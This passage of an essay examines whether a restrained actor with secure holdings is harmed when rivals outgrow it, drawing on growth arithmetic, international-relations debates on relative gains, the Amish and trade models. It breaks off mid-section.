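# Does Being Outcompeted Matter If Your Holdings Are Secure?

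## Two ways of being outcompeted

An actor, such as a firm, a family, a country or a whole way of life, is outcompeted when its rivals grow faster than it does. It may fall behind because it lacks ability, or because it chooses to give up some growth for leisure, caution or moral limits. How much this harms the actor depends heavily on whether its rivals can take what it already has. Being small is dangerous if they can, but writers disagree about whether it matters at all if they cannot.

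In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two outcomes that the word "outcompeted" can describe. He imagines a population in which some agents keep up activities they enjoy for their own sake, such as friendship, art, sport and conversation, while others drop everything that does not help them produce more or make more copies of themselves. The efficient agents might gradually acquire the resources of the agents who enjoy life until the latter have none left and go extinct, which is what typically happens when one organism outcompetes another. But the agents who enjoy life might instead survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily falls. Bostrom regards even that outcome as a disaster, because of what the efficient agents would do with resources that others could have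 used better.

The spread of farming is a historical case of extinction, or something close to it. As Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Farmers were better at capturing and holding territory, but they were not obviously better off, since early farmers were more malnourished and diseased.

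### The arithmetic of a falling share

Losing share without losing property looks quite different. Suppose two actors each start with holdings worth 100. One's holdings grow at 2% a year and the other's at 5%, and neither takes anything from the other.

| Years elapsed | Slower actor (2% a year) | Faster actor (5% a year) | Slower actor's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
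| 50 | 269 | 1,147 | 19% |
| 100 | 724 | 13,150 | 5% |
| 200 | 5,248 | 1,729,258 | 0.3% |

After a century the slower actor is about 7 times richer than it was and holds about 5% of the total. After two centuries it is about 52 times richer and holds about 0.3%.

The slower actor's share after *t* years is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.02)^*t*). This formula depends only on the ratio of the two growth factors, so the share would follow the same path if the slower actor did not grow at all and its rival grew 2.9% a year, or if the slower actor lost 1% of its wealth every year and its rival gained 1.9%. We therefore cannot tell from a falling share alone whether the owner's wealth is growing, constant or shrinking.

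Shares change only if growth rates differ. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives an example. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size a century later. How fast a private fortune grows depends mostly on how much its owner saves and what return they earn. For an economy in which machines do all the work, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) lists four conditions under which income inequality would stabilise, though at a very high level: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. If some people persistently save more than others, their incomes pull further and further ahead.

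An owner who spends more now to pursue other aims fails the saving condition more or less by definition. Saving rates matter in today's economies too. *Wealth and income inequality in the long run* (Lieberknecht and Vermeulen, 2022) finds that the richest people's shares of wealth and income moved together over the past century in France and the United States. The paper explains this with a growth model in which the link between the two shares depends on how much the rich save relative to the whole economy.

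Investors can also lose share by being cautious. According to *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), a mathematical study of investors with differing beliefs and tastes, the less risk-averse investor survives in the long run in a growing economy, although being too aggressive can also lead to ruin.

An actor can fall behind even while following the same growth rule as everyone else, if growth speeds up with size. Forethought considers this plausible once AI can do both mental and physical work, because an economy could then turn its output directly into more labour. It acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to current size. If two economies of size 2 and size 1 start out growing at 2% and 1% a year, then after forty years the larger one has reached 10 and is growing at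 10% a year, while the smaller one has reached about 1.7 and is growing at about 1.7%. The smaller economy has grown by two thirds, but its share of the total has fallen from a third to a seventh.

The figures in the table illustrate what happens if a gap of three percentage points lasts for two hundred years, but it may not last. Lagging countries can copy technologies that the leaders had to discover, which is how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. Forethought treats this as the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. Within economies, Trammell and Patel argue that capital accumulation has historically lowered the return on capital and raised wages, so inequality from this source tended to correct itself. They expect full automation to remove that correction.

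Japan since the mid-1990s is fairly close to a real example. Its share of the world economy fell from 17.9% in 1994 to an estimated 3.65% in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes' *GDP of Japan*, which uses International Monetary Fund figures. Its output in yen rose from about 522 trillion in 1994 to 609 trillion in 2024, according to FRED's *Nominal Gross Domestic Product (GDP) for Japan*. Trading Economics puts average annual growth between 1995 and 2024 at 0.78%, which compounds to an economy roughly a quarter larger. The comparison is rough because the world share is calculated in dollars, so a weaker yen exaggerates the fall, and because output measures what a country produces in a year rather than what it owns. Still, Japan lost most of its share of the world economy without being conquered or looted.

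Some technical terms hide the difference between losing share and losing wealth. Economists who study which investors prosper in a market say that an investor "vanishes" if its share of total wealth converges to zero and "survives" if its share stays above some positive level (e.g. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*). By that standard, the slower actor in the table is on its way to vanishing, even as it becomes 52 times richer. Conversely, *A continuous-time asset market game with short-lived assets* (2020) describes an investment strategy that drives sufficiently different strategies out of the market, even though the wealth of an investor who follows it may shrink towards zero. That investor could have avoided the loss by holding only cash. Anyone using a theorem about which investors survive to judge who ends up poor therefore needs to check whether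 it concerns share or wealth.

### Restraint, holdings and share

A restrained actor forgoes some growth or power for other aims, such as safety, leisure or moral limits. Ichiwa, a Kyoto shop that has sold toasted rice cakes to travellers since the year 1000, is a small example. The NZ Herald counts it among the old Japanese businesses that have endured by putting tradition and stability ahead of profit and growth. RetailWire's *Japanese retailer in business for 1,020 years and counting* quotes Kenji Matsuoka, a professor emeritus at Ryukoku University, who contrasts such firms with the textbook enterprise that maximises profit, size and market share: "Their No. 1 priority is carrying on." Ichiwa is still open, though it presumably accounts for a far smaller part of Japan's food trade than it did of Kyoto's a thousand years ago.

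An actor's absolute holdings are how much it owns, regardless of what others own. Its relative share is its holdings as a fraction of everyone's. If a family owns one of the ten houses in a village and a developer builds ninety more there, the family's absolute holdings are still one house, but its relative share falls from a tenth to a hundredth.

Defence dominance means that protecting holdings takes far fewer resources than seizing them. A safe-deposit box is an example. The customer pays a small yearly fee, while a burglar would need heavy tools, accomplices and an undisturbed weekend in the vault. Distance can have the same effect. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, could maintain their way of life because farming peoples did not yet have ships that could reach them.

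Scholars of international relations have tried to measure the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose the ratio is 20, so that an attacker must spend 20 for every 1 the defender spends. In the example of the two actors, the faster one is about 18 times as rich as the slower one after a century and about 330 times as rich after two. If both spent the same fraction of their wealth on arms, the faster one could overwhelm the slower one's defences soon after the hundredth year.

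A shrinking minority can stay safe even after its rivals can afford to attack it, because the attack may not be worth making. If the defender puts a tenth of its holdings into defence and an attacker has to spend 20 times as much to overcome it, the attacker spends twice what the holdings are worth and makes a loss however rich it is. This assumes that the attacker wants gain and values the holdings roughly as their owner does. An attacker that acted from fear or hatred might accept the loss, which would matter less to it as it grew. So a very small minority is secure only if defence has an enormous advantage or its rivals have no strong reason to attack apart from profit.

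Secure holdings, then, are property that others cannot take or destroy by force, theft or sabotage without losing more than they gain. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, model how such security might arise. They distinguish weapons, used to take property, from fortifications, used to protect it, and study the possibility of an equilibrium in which nobody puts resources into weapons and claims to property are fully secure.

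This kind of security can slow an actor's growth. Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) describes a predatory dynasty and its prey over generations. The generations of prey that spend resources on deterring attack accumulate productive capital more slowly than earlier generations that put up with some predation. An actor may therefore lose share partly because it has spent resources on security.

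### What security covers and what it leaves open

Security from attack covers four kinds of loss. Seizure is taking property by force, as when armed men carry off a harvest. Conquest is taking territory and control over the people in it. Theft is taking property by stealth, whether from a house or a bank account. Sabotage is destroying or disabling property without taking it, as when a rival burns down a warehouse.

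An actor that is safe from all four can still end up worse off because of what others do. The most ordinary way is through prices. Trammell and Patel describe a desert in which a few people own all the oases and live by selling water. An owner who digs a new well earns more but also starts to lower the price of water for every other seller. A neighbour who dug nothing then earns less from the same wells, even though no one has trespassed on their land.

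Others may also refuse to trade. Forethought argues that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could in principle stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them, though it would be worse off in the short run. Export controls on AI chips are a limited version of such a refusal, and a country subject to them keeps every chip it already owns.

New laws are a less clear-cut case. Bostrom treats legislation that unfairly favours the stronger party as a subtle form of robbery, alongside coups and raids. He has a point, since the owner can lose just as much. But a wall or a lock gives no protection against a tax, a licensing rule or a change in owners' rights, so security from attack, as the term is used here, does not cover changes in law. It does not cover bad bargains either. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion guide to Bostrom's later book on AI, predicts that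 biological humans in a machine-run economy would do quite well if they had some capital, did not multiply too fast, and did not have too much of their property stolen or artfully manoeuvred away from them. Security from attack would prevent the theft, but not all of the manoeuvring.

Finally, others may claim things that nobody owns. According to Forethought, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used collectors in space to capture much of the rest would take nothing from existing owners, but their combined share of the energy in use would become tiny.

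We will assume that a restrained actor is safe from seizure, conquest, theft and sabotage, now and for as long as its share keeps shrinking. This is false for many real actors, but assuming it removes the most obvious reason to fear being outcompeted. Any remaining harm must come from the shrinking share itself.

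## The argument that a secure minority loses nothing important

The simplest reply to worries about a shrinking share is that an actor lives on what it owns, however much others own. A family whose village grows from ten houses to a hundred still has a roof that keeps out as much rain as before. Anyone who thinks the family has lost something needs to say what it is.

According to the persistence argument, which generalises this reply, a restrained actor with secure holdings loses nothing important when its relative share shrinks. The argument depends on four premises, and each has its own critics.

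| Premise | Claim | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Others cannot take or destroy the actor's holdings at a cost worth paying. | Institutions that the actor no longer influences may change the laws that define its property. |
| No decline | The actor's absolute holdings do not fall. | The same holdings may buy less as others grow. |
| Absolute interests | The actor's welfare depends on how much it owns, whatever others own. | The actor may care what others do with resources that nobody owns yet. |
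| Independence | Others do not control anything the actor needs. | A small actor may get worse prices, worse bargains and no say in shared rules. |

Prices appear twice in the table because holdings can be measured in two ways. If we measure them by what they will buy, they decline when their purchasing power falls. If we measure them in acres or tonnes, they have not declined, and the actor's problem is that it needs things only others sell.

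The conclusion follows from the premises if they are read strictly. If the actor holds *h* and everyone else holds *r*, the actor's share is *h* / (*h* + *r*), which falls towards zero as *r* grows. But if the actor's welfare depends on *h* alone, it stays the same however large *r* becomes. An objector therefore has to show how *r* could affect the actor's welfare while *h* stays fixed, perhaps through prices or votes.

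The argument compares the actor's position with the one it would have had if others had not grown. It leaves out the wealth the actor could have gained by growing as fast as they did. A family that takes every Sunday off for a century gives up a good deal of income, but it knew that when it chose to rest. The dispute is about whether the family loses something more because its neighbours worked on Sundays.

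Almost nobody satisfies the independence premise. The family in the village needs a road, a water supply and a doctor, and it controls none of them. Defenders of the argument can use a weaker version of the premise, in which others control some of the things the actor needs but keep supplying them on tolerable terms, however small the actor's share becomes. This version is harder to judge, because a village of a hundred houses may support a better doctor than a village of ten but may also drain the well.

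### Choosing a country to retire to

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson made this kind of argument about a future in which robots are far more capable than people. His law and economics students had told him they wanted robots to be weak, short-lived and lower in status than humans. Most of the experts he had met at a workshop would accept impressive robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing something, and asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. They would want a place that had a use for their skills, sold the things they liked cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Few, he argued, would look for a nation of sickly people they could outrank, or decide by comparing surveys of national values.

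A retiree needs even less, having no skills left to sell. Hanson thought that humans among much more capable robots would be in roughly this position, and that their main concern should be whether the robots obeyed the law well enough to respect human property. If they did, human savings should buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world. This is the persistence argument applied to people who live on their savings. On this view, the retiree's share of the country's wealth may be tiny, but that is unimportant.

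Hanson relied mainly on having one law for everyone. He expected humans to have a long and prosperous future if the robots settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected people. A shared law could plausibly help a weak minority because a majority that made an exception for one group would make its own weaker members wonder whether they were next, and they might resist. But legal systems have often taken one group's property while leaving everyone else's alone. A reader who replied to Hanson added that fair markets have existed only where something stopped powerful elites from cheating, so the law would also have to prevent anyone from centralising power.

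Hanson allowed several exceptions to his claim that other people's values hardly matter. We might dislike people who crowd shared goods such as hiking trails. We might like people who share our tastes in food, because local shops would then stock more of it. We might also care directly about what others value, which he called having meddling preferences. In a democracy, large numbers of newcomers might vote to overturn the law under which we prosper, and very unhappy ones might revolt. Hanson expected peace and productivity to outweigh the smaller effects in most cases.

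That judgement is more convincing in its original setting than for a shrinking minority. Hanson listed the exceptions while discussing which immigrants a country should admit, so he was writing from the established population's position. A retiree among ever richer and more numerous locals is in the opposite position. Ten extra hikers on a trail are a nuisance, but ten thousand would change what it is like to walk there. Similarly, a minority that falls from a third of the electorate to a thousandth can no longer block anything. Growth can also help, because a rich country can afford to build more trails. The exceptions do not refute Hanson, but we cannot assume they stay small as the minority's share falls.

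The comparison with retirees also makes the minority's position look better than it is. Retirees choose their country and can move if it disappoints them, but an actor whose neighbours outgrow it did not choose those neighbours or their laws, and may have nowhere else to go.

### Ignoring one's competitors

Assadi reaches a related idea by asking how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, or a strong enough agreement among many states, could prevent this by banning practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Both require powerful actors to act together, whereas a strong defensive advantage lets each group keep its own way of life without persuading anyone else to do the same.

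Assadi makes a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government will form, a 70% chance that strong coordination will then fail as well, and a 70% chance that defence will have no strong advantage either. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, leaving aside the possibility of extinction. If we became confident that defence would have a strong advantage and cut the last figure to 20%, the minimum would drop to about 10%. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether secure minorities are possible.

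Assadi's historical example is the Andamanese, whom the sea protected as well as a strong defence would have, without using any of their own resources. Some of them still live by hunting and gathering.

The islanders became less secure once ships arrived. Britain founded a permanent penal settlement on the Andaman Islands in 1858. The Great Andamanese, who lived nearest to it, fell from several thousand people to a few dozen within about a century, largely because of diseases the newcomers brought. The Sentinelese, on a smaller island to the west, have kept their isolation, partly by shooting arrows at visitors and partly because Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. The islanders' original defence failed because other people's technology improved, not because of anything the islanders did. The most isolated group now relies on a large state's willingness to keep boats away.

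This is a problem for any restrained actor whose security depends on what its rivals cannot yet do. If the rivals keep growing and inventing while the actor stands still, it may be secure for a thousand years and then quickly lose that security. The persistence argument requires a lasting defensive advantage, so Assadi specifies one that is both strong and stable.

Some futurists hope that outer space will make holdings secure. The distances or the physics may favour defenders, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing in one can affect another. Groups with uncompetitive values might then compete as hard as anyone in the short run, and turn to what they value once they were out of reach. A group that relaxed too early might not survive until then.

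Assadi doubts whether this would work. It is unclear whether the most advanced technology will favour defence. Even if it does, people might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future, and they may be unwilling to. Assadi also argues elsewhere in the paper that competition can change what actors want, so a group that spent many generations competing might come to value different things.

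Assadi's claim also has an important condition, which is that competition may lose its power to shape the world if groups can ignore their rivals "without ceding the opportunity to determine what will happen in the future". Before ships came, the Andamanese could decide what happened on their islands, but farmers decided what happened nearly everywhere else. The islanders had lost nothing by the standard of the persistence argument, but almost everything by the standard of someone who wanted hunting and gathering to remain the usual human way of life.

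### Do states care about relative gains?

The premise of absolute interests has a long history in the study of international relations. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) defines absolute gains as the direct benefits that states receive from cooperating. Relative gains depend on how one state's benefits compare with another's. If a trade agreement would make country A richer by 10 and country B richer by 50, A would gain 10 in absolute terms but lose 40 relative to B. Scholars in the liberal tradition expect A to sign because it ends up richer. Many realists, who stress rivalry and the lack of any authority above states, expect A to hesitate.

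Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in the late 1980s that a state's utility must include a term for relative as well as absolute gains. If *V* is the state's own gain and *W* its partner's, its utility is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. For A, the agreement is worth 10 − 40*k*, so A refuses if *k* is greater than a quarter. If *k* is simply part of what a state wants, the state still minds falling behind when its property is perfectly safe, and the persistence argument fails for it.

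*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) offers a different explanation and the strongest formal support for the persistence argument. Powell used a game-theoretic model to trace states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, and treated many of the differences between liberal and realist theories as special cases. The most important constraint is the possibility of force. A richer rival can turn its relative advantage into an absolute gain by attacking, so even a state that cares only about its own wealth has reason to watch its rival's. This reason weakens as fighting becomes more expensive.

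*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's essay from 2025, explains the approach with a comparison from economics. A firm in a crowded market and a monopolist set very different prices, but economists attribute this to their circumstances, since both want profit. Likewise, the essay argues, we learn little by assuming that states seek either absolute or relative gains. How much a state worries about relative gains needs to be explained, and its security explains much of it.

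Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* describes how trade can become dangerous. An agreement creates new wealth, and each government can spend its share on schools, parks and health care or on weapons. A state may prefer no trade at all to an agreement that heavily favors its partner, because the partner could later spend its gains on weapons.

An invented example with two players shows how the cost of fighting enters. A and B each start with wealth of 100, and each wants only to maximise its own final wealth. The game has two moves:

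1. A accepts or rejects the trade agreement. If A accepts, A has 110 and B has 150. If A rejects it, both stay at 100.
2. B decides whether to attack. If B attacks, each side loses a fixed amount in the fighting, and the winner takes everything that both of them own.

Suppose the odds of winning a war equal the square of the ratio of the two sides' wealth, so that the richer side has a more than proportional advantage. After the agreement, B's odds are (150/110)², or about 1.86 to 1, which is a 65% chance of winning. The total at stake is 260, so B can expect about 169 from a war before subtracting the cost of fighting.

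| Agreement | Cost of fighting, each side | B's expected wealth if it attacks | B's wealth if it does not | B's choice | A's expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 100 | Peace | 100 |
| A gains 10, B gains 50 | 30 | 139 | 150 | Peace | 110 |
| A gains 10, B gains 50 | 10 | 159 | 150 | Attack | 81 |
| Both gain 30 | 10 | 120 | 130 | Peace | 130 |

When fighting costs each side 30, A accepts the lopsided agreement and ends up with 110. When fighting costs 10, A expects to end up with 81 if it accepts, so it rejects the agreement and keeps its 100. The agreement becomes acceptable once fighting costs more than about 19. A has the same goal in every row of the table and would sign an agreement that made both sides richer by 30, so an observer who took its refusal as resentment of B's success would be mistaken.

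If B keeps growing, its chance of victory approaches certainty, but it can win at most the 110 that A owns. If an attack would cost B more than that, A's holdings are secure however rich B becomes, and A loses its reason to care about relative gains.

How far this supports the persistence argument depends on how else B's wealth could affect A's welfare. In the example, B can affect A only by attacking it, so making war unprofitable removes the entire problem. In the real world, B might also outbid A for land or write the rules for an industry in which A works. The example provides no evidence about whether those effects are large, but it does show that we should not take the anxieties of insecure states as evidence that a small share is bad in itself.

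### The replies to Powell, and a world of many states

Grieco and Powell disagreed about how to interpret the term for relative gains. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, accepted that the term might be appropriate in a particular model but denied that every model needs it. The term could be a "reduced form", a shorthand for the outcome of a process that the model leaves out. In the example above, we could describe A as having a high *k* when losses from fighting are small and a *k* of zero when they are large. That would correctly predict A's choice about the lopsided agreement but would not explain it. Powell thought Grieco did not seem to regard the term as a shorthand.

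Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, debating which assumptions about preferences and constraints were useful. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but argued that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. This matters for the persistence argument because security from attack would remove only the sources that depend on force. A state with a strong defence could still fear that a richer partner would drive harder bargains.

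Evidence about how people choose does not fit a fixed *k* very well. *Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* reports that the importance of relative gains varies with the individual's beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the situation. People also often follow other principles, such as equity. These findings are easier to reconcile with Powell's view than with the idea that everyone always cares equally about falling behind. But they also suggest that some people care about fairness between themselves and others, and such an actor could object to a widening gap even if it felt completely safe.

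Duncan Snidal found in 1991 that concern for relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states, but matters much less when there are more. If two states each care only about their lead over the other, no agreement can satisfy both, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. When there is a third state, two states can both gain on it by cooperating.

Suppose state A judges an agreement only by comparing its own gain with the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, an agreement that gives A 10 and B 50 leaves A 40 behind. If there are ten other states and nine of them gain nothing, their average gain is 5, so A is 5 ahead. A breaks even when there are six states in total, and with more than six it accepts the agreement even though it has no interest in absolute gains. Refusing would also be risky, because B could offer the same terms to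 another state.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal replied with a further proof, meant to show that his main result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. He had already granted that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are especially central. This exception matters for a restrained actor because a world of many similar states does not stay that way if one persistently outgrows the others. Once a single rival holds most of the world's wealth, the actor is close to the two-state case again. Snidal's result is therefore most reassuring when the actor is losing share to many separate competitors.

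Even if the restrained actor is content to fall behind, it could be hurt by rivals that care about relative gains. An essay published by E-International Relations predicts that globalisation will make fighting costlier and absolute gains more important. But the IMF (2026) describes a world in which countries use trade policy to advance geopolitical aims, and it assumes that rival governments care about more than their own absolute welfare. Such a government may accept a loss to impose a larger one on a competitor, and it can do so with tariffs, without touching the competitor's property.

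A very small share may give some protection from rivals. A government that wants to stay ahead gains little by harming an actor with 0.3% of the world's wealth, since that actor was never going to overtake it. Rivalry is most intense between near equals, so an actor that is far behind may attract less hostility than one in second place. Measures aimed at someone else could still harm it.

The 2025 essay raises a different difficulty. When two parties divide something of fixed size, such as a strip of territory, one can get more only if the other gets less. The essay's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which reaffirmed the existing position. The essay describes this as a relative loss for India, which had wanted more, regardless of any goodwill that followed. A defender of the persistence argument can accept this point for anything the parties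 have yet to divide. Once each side has a secure portion, growth by one side does not shrink the other's portion. The difficulty remains for unclaimed resources and for choices among several agreements that would all benefit both sides.

### The Amish

The Amish are Christian communities, nearly all in the United States, that restrict their use of technology. Most Amish households do not own a car or connect to the public electricity grid, and their children usually finish formal schooling at about fourteen. If forgoing productive technology always led to a shrinking share, the Amish should have been dwindling relative to their neighbours for a century.

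The Amish, however, have become a larger share of the American population. Their numbers grew from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 today, while the population of the United States grew from about 76 million to about 340 million. That took them from about one American in 15,000 to about one in 850. They grew by having large families and keeping most of their children in the church. Their share of the country's wealth has probably risen too, since their average wealth would have had to fall about eighteenfold relative to that of other Americans to offset their larger share of the population.

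Restraint in one respect need not reduce an actor's overall share, because that share depends on the combined effect of everything the actor does. The Amish limit their use of machinery but have large families. Their share of the population has not shrunk, so their example cannot show that a minority does well when its share shrinks. They are better evidence about security and independence, because they are still a tiny part of the country they live in.

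The Amish depend on others for their security. They are pacifists who refuse military service, and they rely on American courts, police and armed forces for protection. They pay income and property taxes, but they could not replace these services themselves. The arrangement has protected their farms from raiders and foreign armies, but not always from the government. In 1961 federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax, and sold the horses at auction. Byler's holdings were secure in the sense used here, since no thief or rival could easily have taken his horses, but the government that protected his property could still seize it.

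Congress responded to such conflicts in 1965 by allowing self-employed members of certain religious groups to opt out of Social Security. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and it fined Amish parents who took theirs out after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that applying the requirement to these parents violated their religious freedom. The decision protected their control over how their children grew up, which the Amish needed in order to persist and could not have secured by owning more land.

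These cases count against the strict independence premise and give some support to the weaker one. The Amish depend on rules made by other people, who have mostly accommodated them even though the Amish have little influence on elections outside a few counties. A constitution that protects religious minorities in general helped them, which fits Hanson's emphasis on a shared law. But they needed exemptions as well as equal treatment, because the school attendance law and the Social Security tax threatened their unusual way of life by applying to everyone alike.

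Accommodation also had limits. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security tax for his workers, even though he and they objected to the system. In 1988, Congress extended the exemption to cover Amish employers and their Amish employees.

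## Terms of trade: what a fixed holding buys as others grow

A household can own the same sheep and pasture for a century while its neighbours grow rich. If it wears its own wool and eats its own mutton, its neighbours' wealth makes little difference. But if it sells the wool to buy bread, its standard of living depends on how much bread the wool will buy, which secure ownership of the sheep does not determine.

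An actor's terms of trade are how much it can buy with each unit of what it sells. Growth elsewhere can improve or worsen them. A household that sells wool and buys bread gains if its neighbours get richer by baking more bread, which makes bread cheaper relative to wool, but loses if they get richer by raising more sheep, which makes wool cheaper. The persistence argument's premise of no decline can therefore hold for one secure owner and fail for a neighbour who buys and sells different goods.

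### Land and manufactures

Imagine an economy with two goods. Land services, *x*, are a year's use of fields and building plots, and their supply is always 2 units. Manufactures, *y*, are things that people can make more of. Everyone has the utility function √(*xy*), so they spend half their wealth on each good, whatever the prices, and someone with only one of the goods has a utility of zero.

A unit of manufactures costs 1 and a unit of land services costs *p*. Half of all spending goes on each good, so the total value of land services, 2*p*, equals the total quantity of manufactures, and *p* is half that quantity.

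Suppose a landowner and a rival each start with 1 unit of land (*x*) and 1 unit of manufactures (*y*). The rent on a unit of land, *p*, is 1 unit of manufactures, and neither has any reason to trade. The rival's manufactures then grow from 1 to 19, which raises the total from 2 to 20 and *p* from 1 to 10. The landowner's unchanged holdings are now worth 11 out of a total of 40, so its share of wealth has fallen from 50% to 27.5%. It rents out 0.45 units of land for 4.5 units of manufactures, which leaves it 0.55 units of land and 5.5 units of manufactures to consume. Its utility has risen from 1 to √(0.55 × 5.5), or about 1.74.

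A manufacturer with 1*y* and no land does much worse. Suppose its rival starts with 1*y* and all the land. At first the manufacturer swaps half its output for half a unit of land services, which gives it a utility of 0.5. Once the rival has 19*y*, the same half unit of manufactures buys only 0.05 units of land services. The manufacturer's utility falls by about two thirds, to √(0.05 × 0.5), or about 0.16, even though it makes as much as before and nobody has robbed it.

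More generally, an owner of *a* units of land services and *b* units of manufactures has wealth *ap* + *b* and utility (*ap* + *b*) / (2√*p*). A rise in *p* helps the owner if its land services are worth more than its manufactures, and hurts it if they are worth less. A smallholder with a quarter of a unit of land services and one unit of manufactures therefore loses as *p* rises towards 4 and gains as *p* rises further.

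| Owner | Holdings | Utility when rival has 1*y* (*p* = 1) | Utility when rival has 7*y* (*p* = 4) | Utility when rival has 19*y* (*p* = 10) | Share of wealth, start to end | Utility without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | 1*x*, 1*y* | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 50% to 27.5% | 1.00 |
| Smallholder | 0.25*x*, 1*y* | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 31% to 9% | 0.50 |
| Manufacturer | 1*y* | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 25% to 2.5% | 0 |

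The smallholder at first rents extra land, so the rising price hurts it. When *p* reaches 4, it wants to use exactly the land it has and stops trading. Above that price, it rents out some of its land and recovers a little. All three owners lose share, but only the landowner ends up better off than it began.

The size of these effects depends on how easily people can replace land with manufactures. The utility function √(*xy*) implies an elasticity of substitution of 1, so people shift their purchases from land to manufactures in proportion to the change in price. The same growth would raise *p* to 100 instead of 10 if the elasticity were one half, and only to about 3.2 if it were 2. Tall buildings, fast trains and better seeds all make land easier to replace.

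Land may also become less scarce. Cheap grain from overseas cut farm rents in late nineteenth-century Britain, although the owners had as many acres as before. The landowner in the example gains because its rival produces more manufactures but no more land. It would have lost if the rival had learned to produce large amounts of what land provides.

### The self-sufficiency limit

An owner can afford what it already has however prices move, because selling everything at market prices would raise exactly enough money to buy it all back. An owner that is free to refuse trade will therefore trade only if it prefers the result to keeping its holdings, so it cannot end up worse off than it could be on its own.

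The two-good example shows this algebraically. Utility with trade is the average of *a*√*p* and *b*/√*p*. An average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, and the product here is *ab* at every price. Utility with trade is therefore at least √(*ab*), which is the owner's utility without trade. By the same reasoning, an owner that can produce things, such as a farm with a workshop, does at least as well with trade as it would with the best combination of goods it could make for itself.

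Price changes can therefore reduce an owner's utility by at most the amount it was gaining from trade. The landowner was gaining nothing from trade at the start, so it had nothing to lose. The smallholder could lose a fifth of its utility, and the manufacturer, whose utility came entirely from trade, could lose all of it.

Countries differ in the same way. Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, use a standard trade model in which a country's real income equals its own productivity multiplied by (1/*s*)^(1/*θ*). Here *s* is the fraction of its spending that goes on its own products, and *θ* measures how strongly trade responds to trade costs. They set *θ* at 4. The formula lets us estimate how much real income a country would lose if all trade stopped:

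| Share of spending on imports | Loss of real income without trade |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 44% |

The first row roughly describes the United States. *The US Gains from Trade*, by Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, reports that Americans spend about 8 cents of every dollar on imports and that estimates of their gains from trade range from 2% to 8% of GDP. A household that makes almost nothing it consumes is far beyond the last row. Most restrained actors probably fall between the two, and smaller ones are less likely to make their own medicines or steel.

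The limit also applies only to what an actor could do alone now. A village that gives up weaving because imported cloth is cheap may have no looms or weavers left when the price of cloth rises. It could have kept some looms in use, but only by giving up part of its gains from trade. A restrained actor that wants to protect itself from price changes may therefore have to give up still more growth.

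Some owners are also not free to refuse trade. Suppose a government taxes land services at 10% of their market value, and the landowner in the example wants to live entirely on its own holdings. When *p* is 1, the tax takes 0.1 units of manufactures. When *p* is 10, it takes the landowner's whole unit of manufactures. The landowner can pay by renting out some land and would still be better off than at the start, but it would no longer be living entirely on its own holdings.

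### When a partner learns to make what you sell

*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Paul Samuelson, 2004) gives a counterexample to many economists' argument that a country as a whole must gain from free trade in the long run, even if some of its workers lose their jobs. The example has two countries and two goods, and everyone spends half their income on each good.

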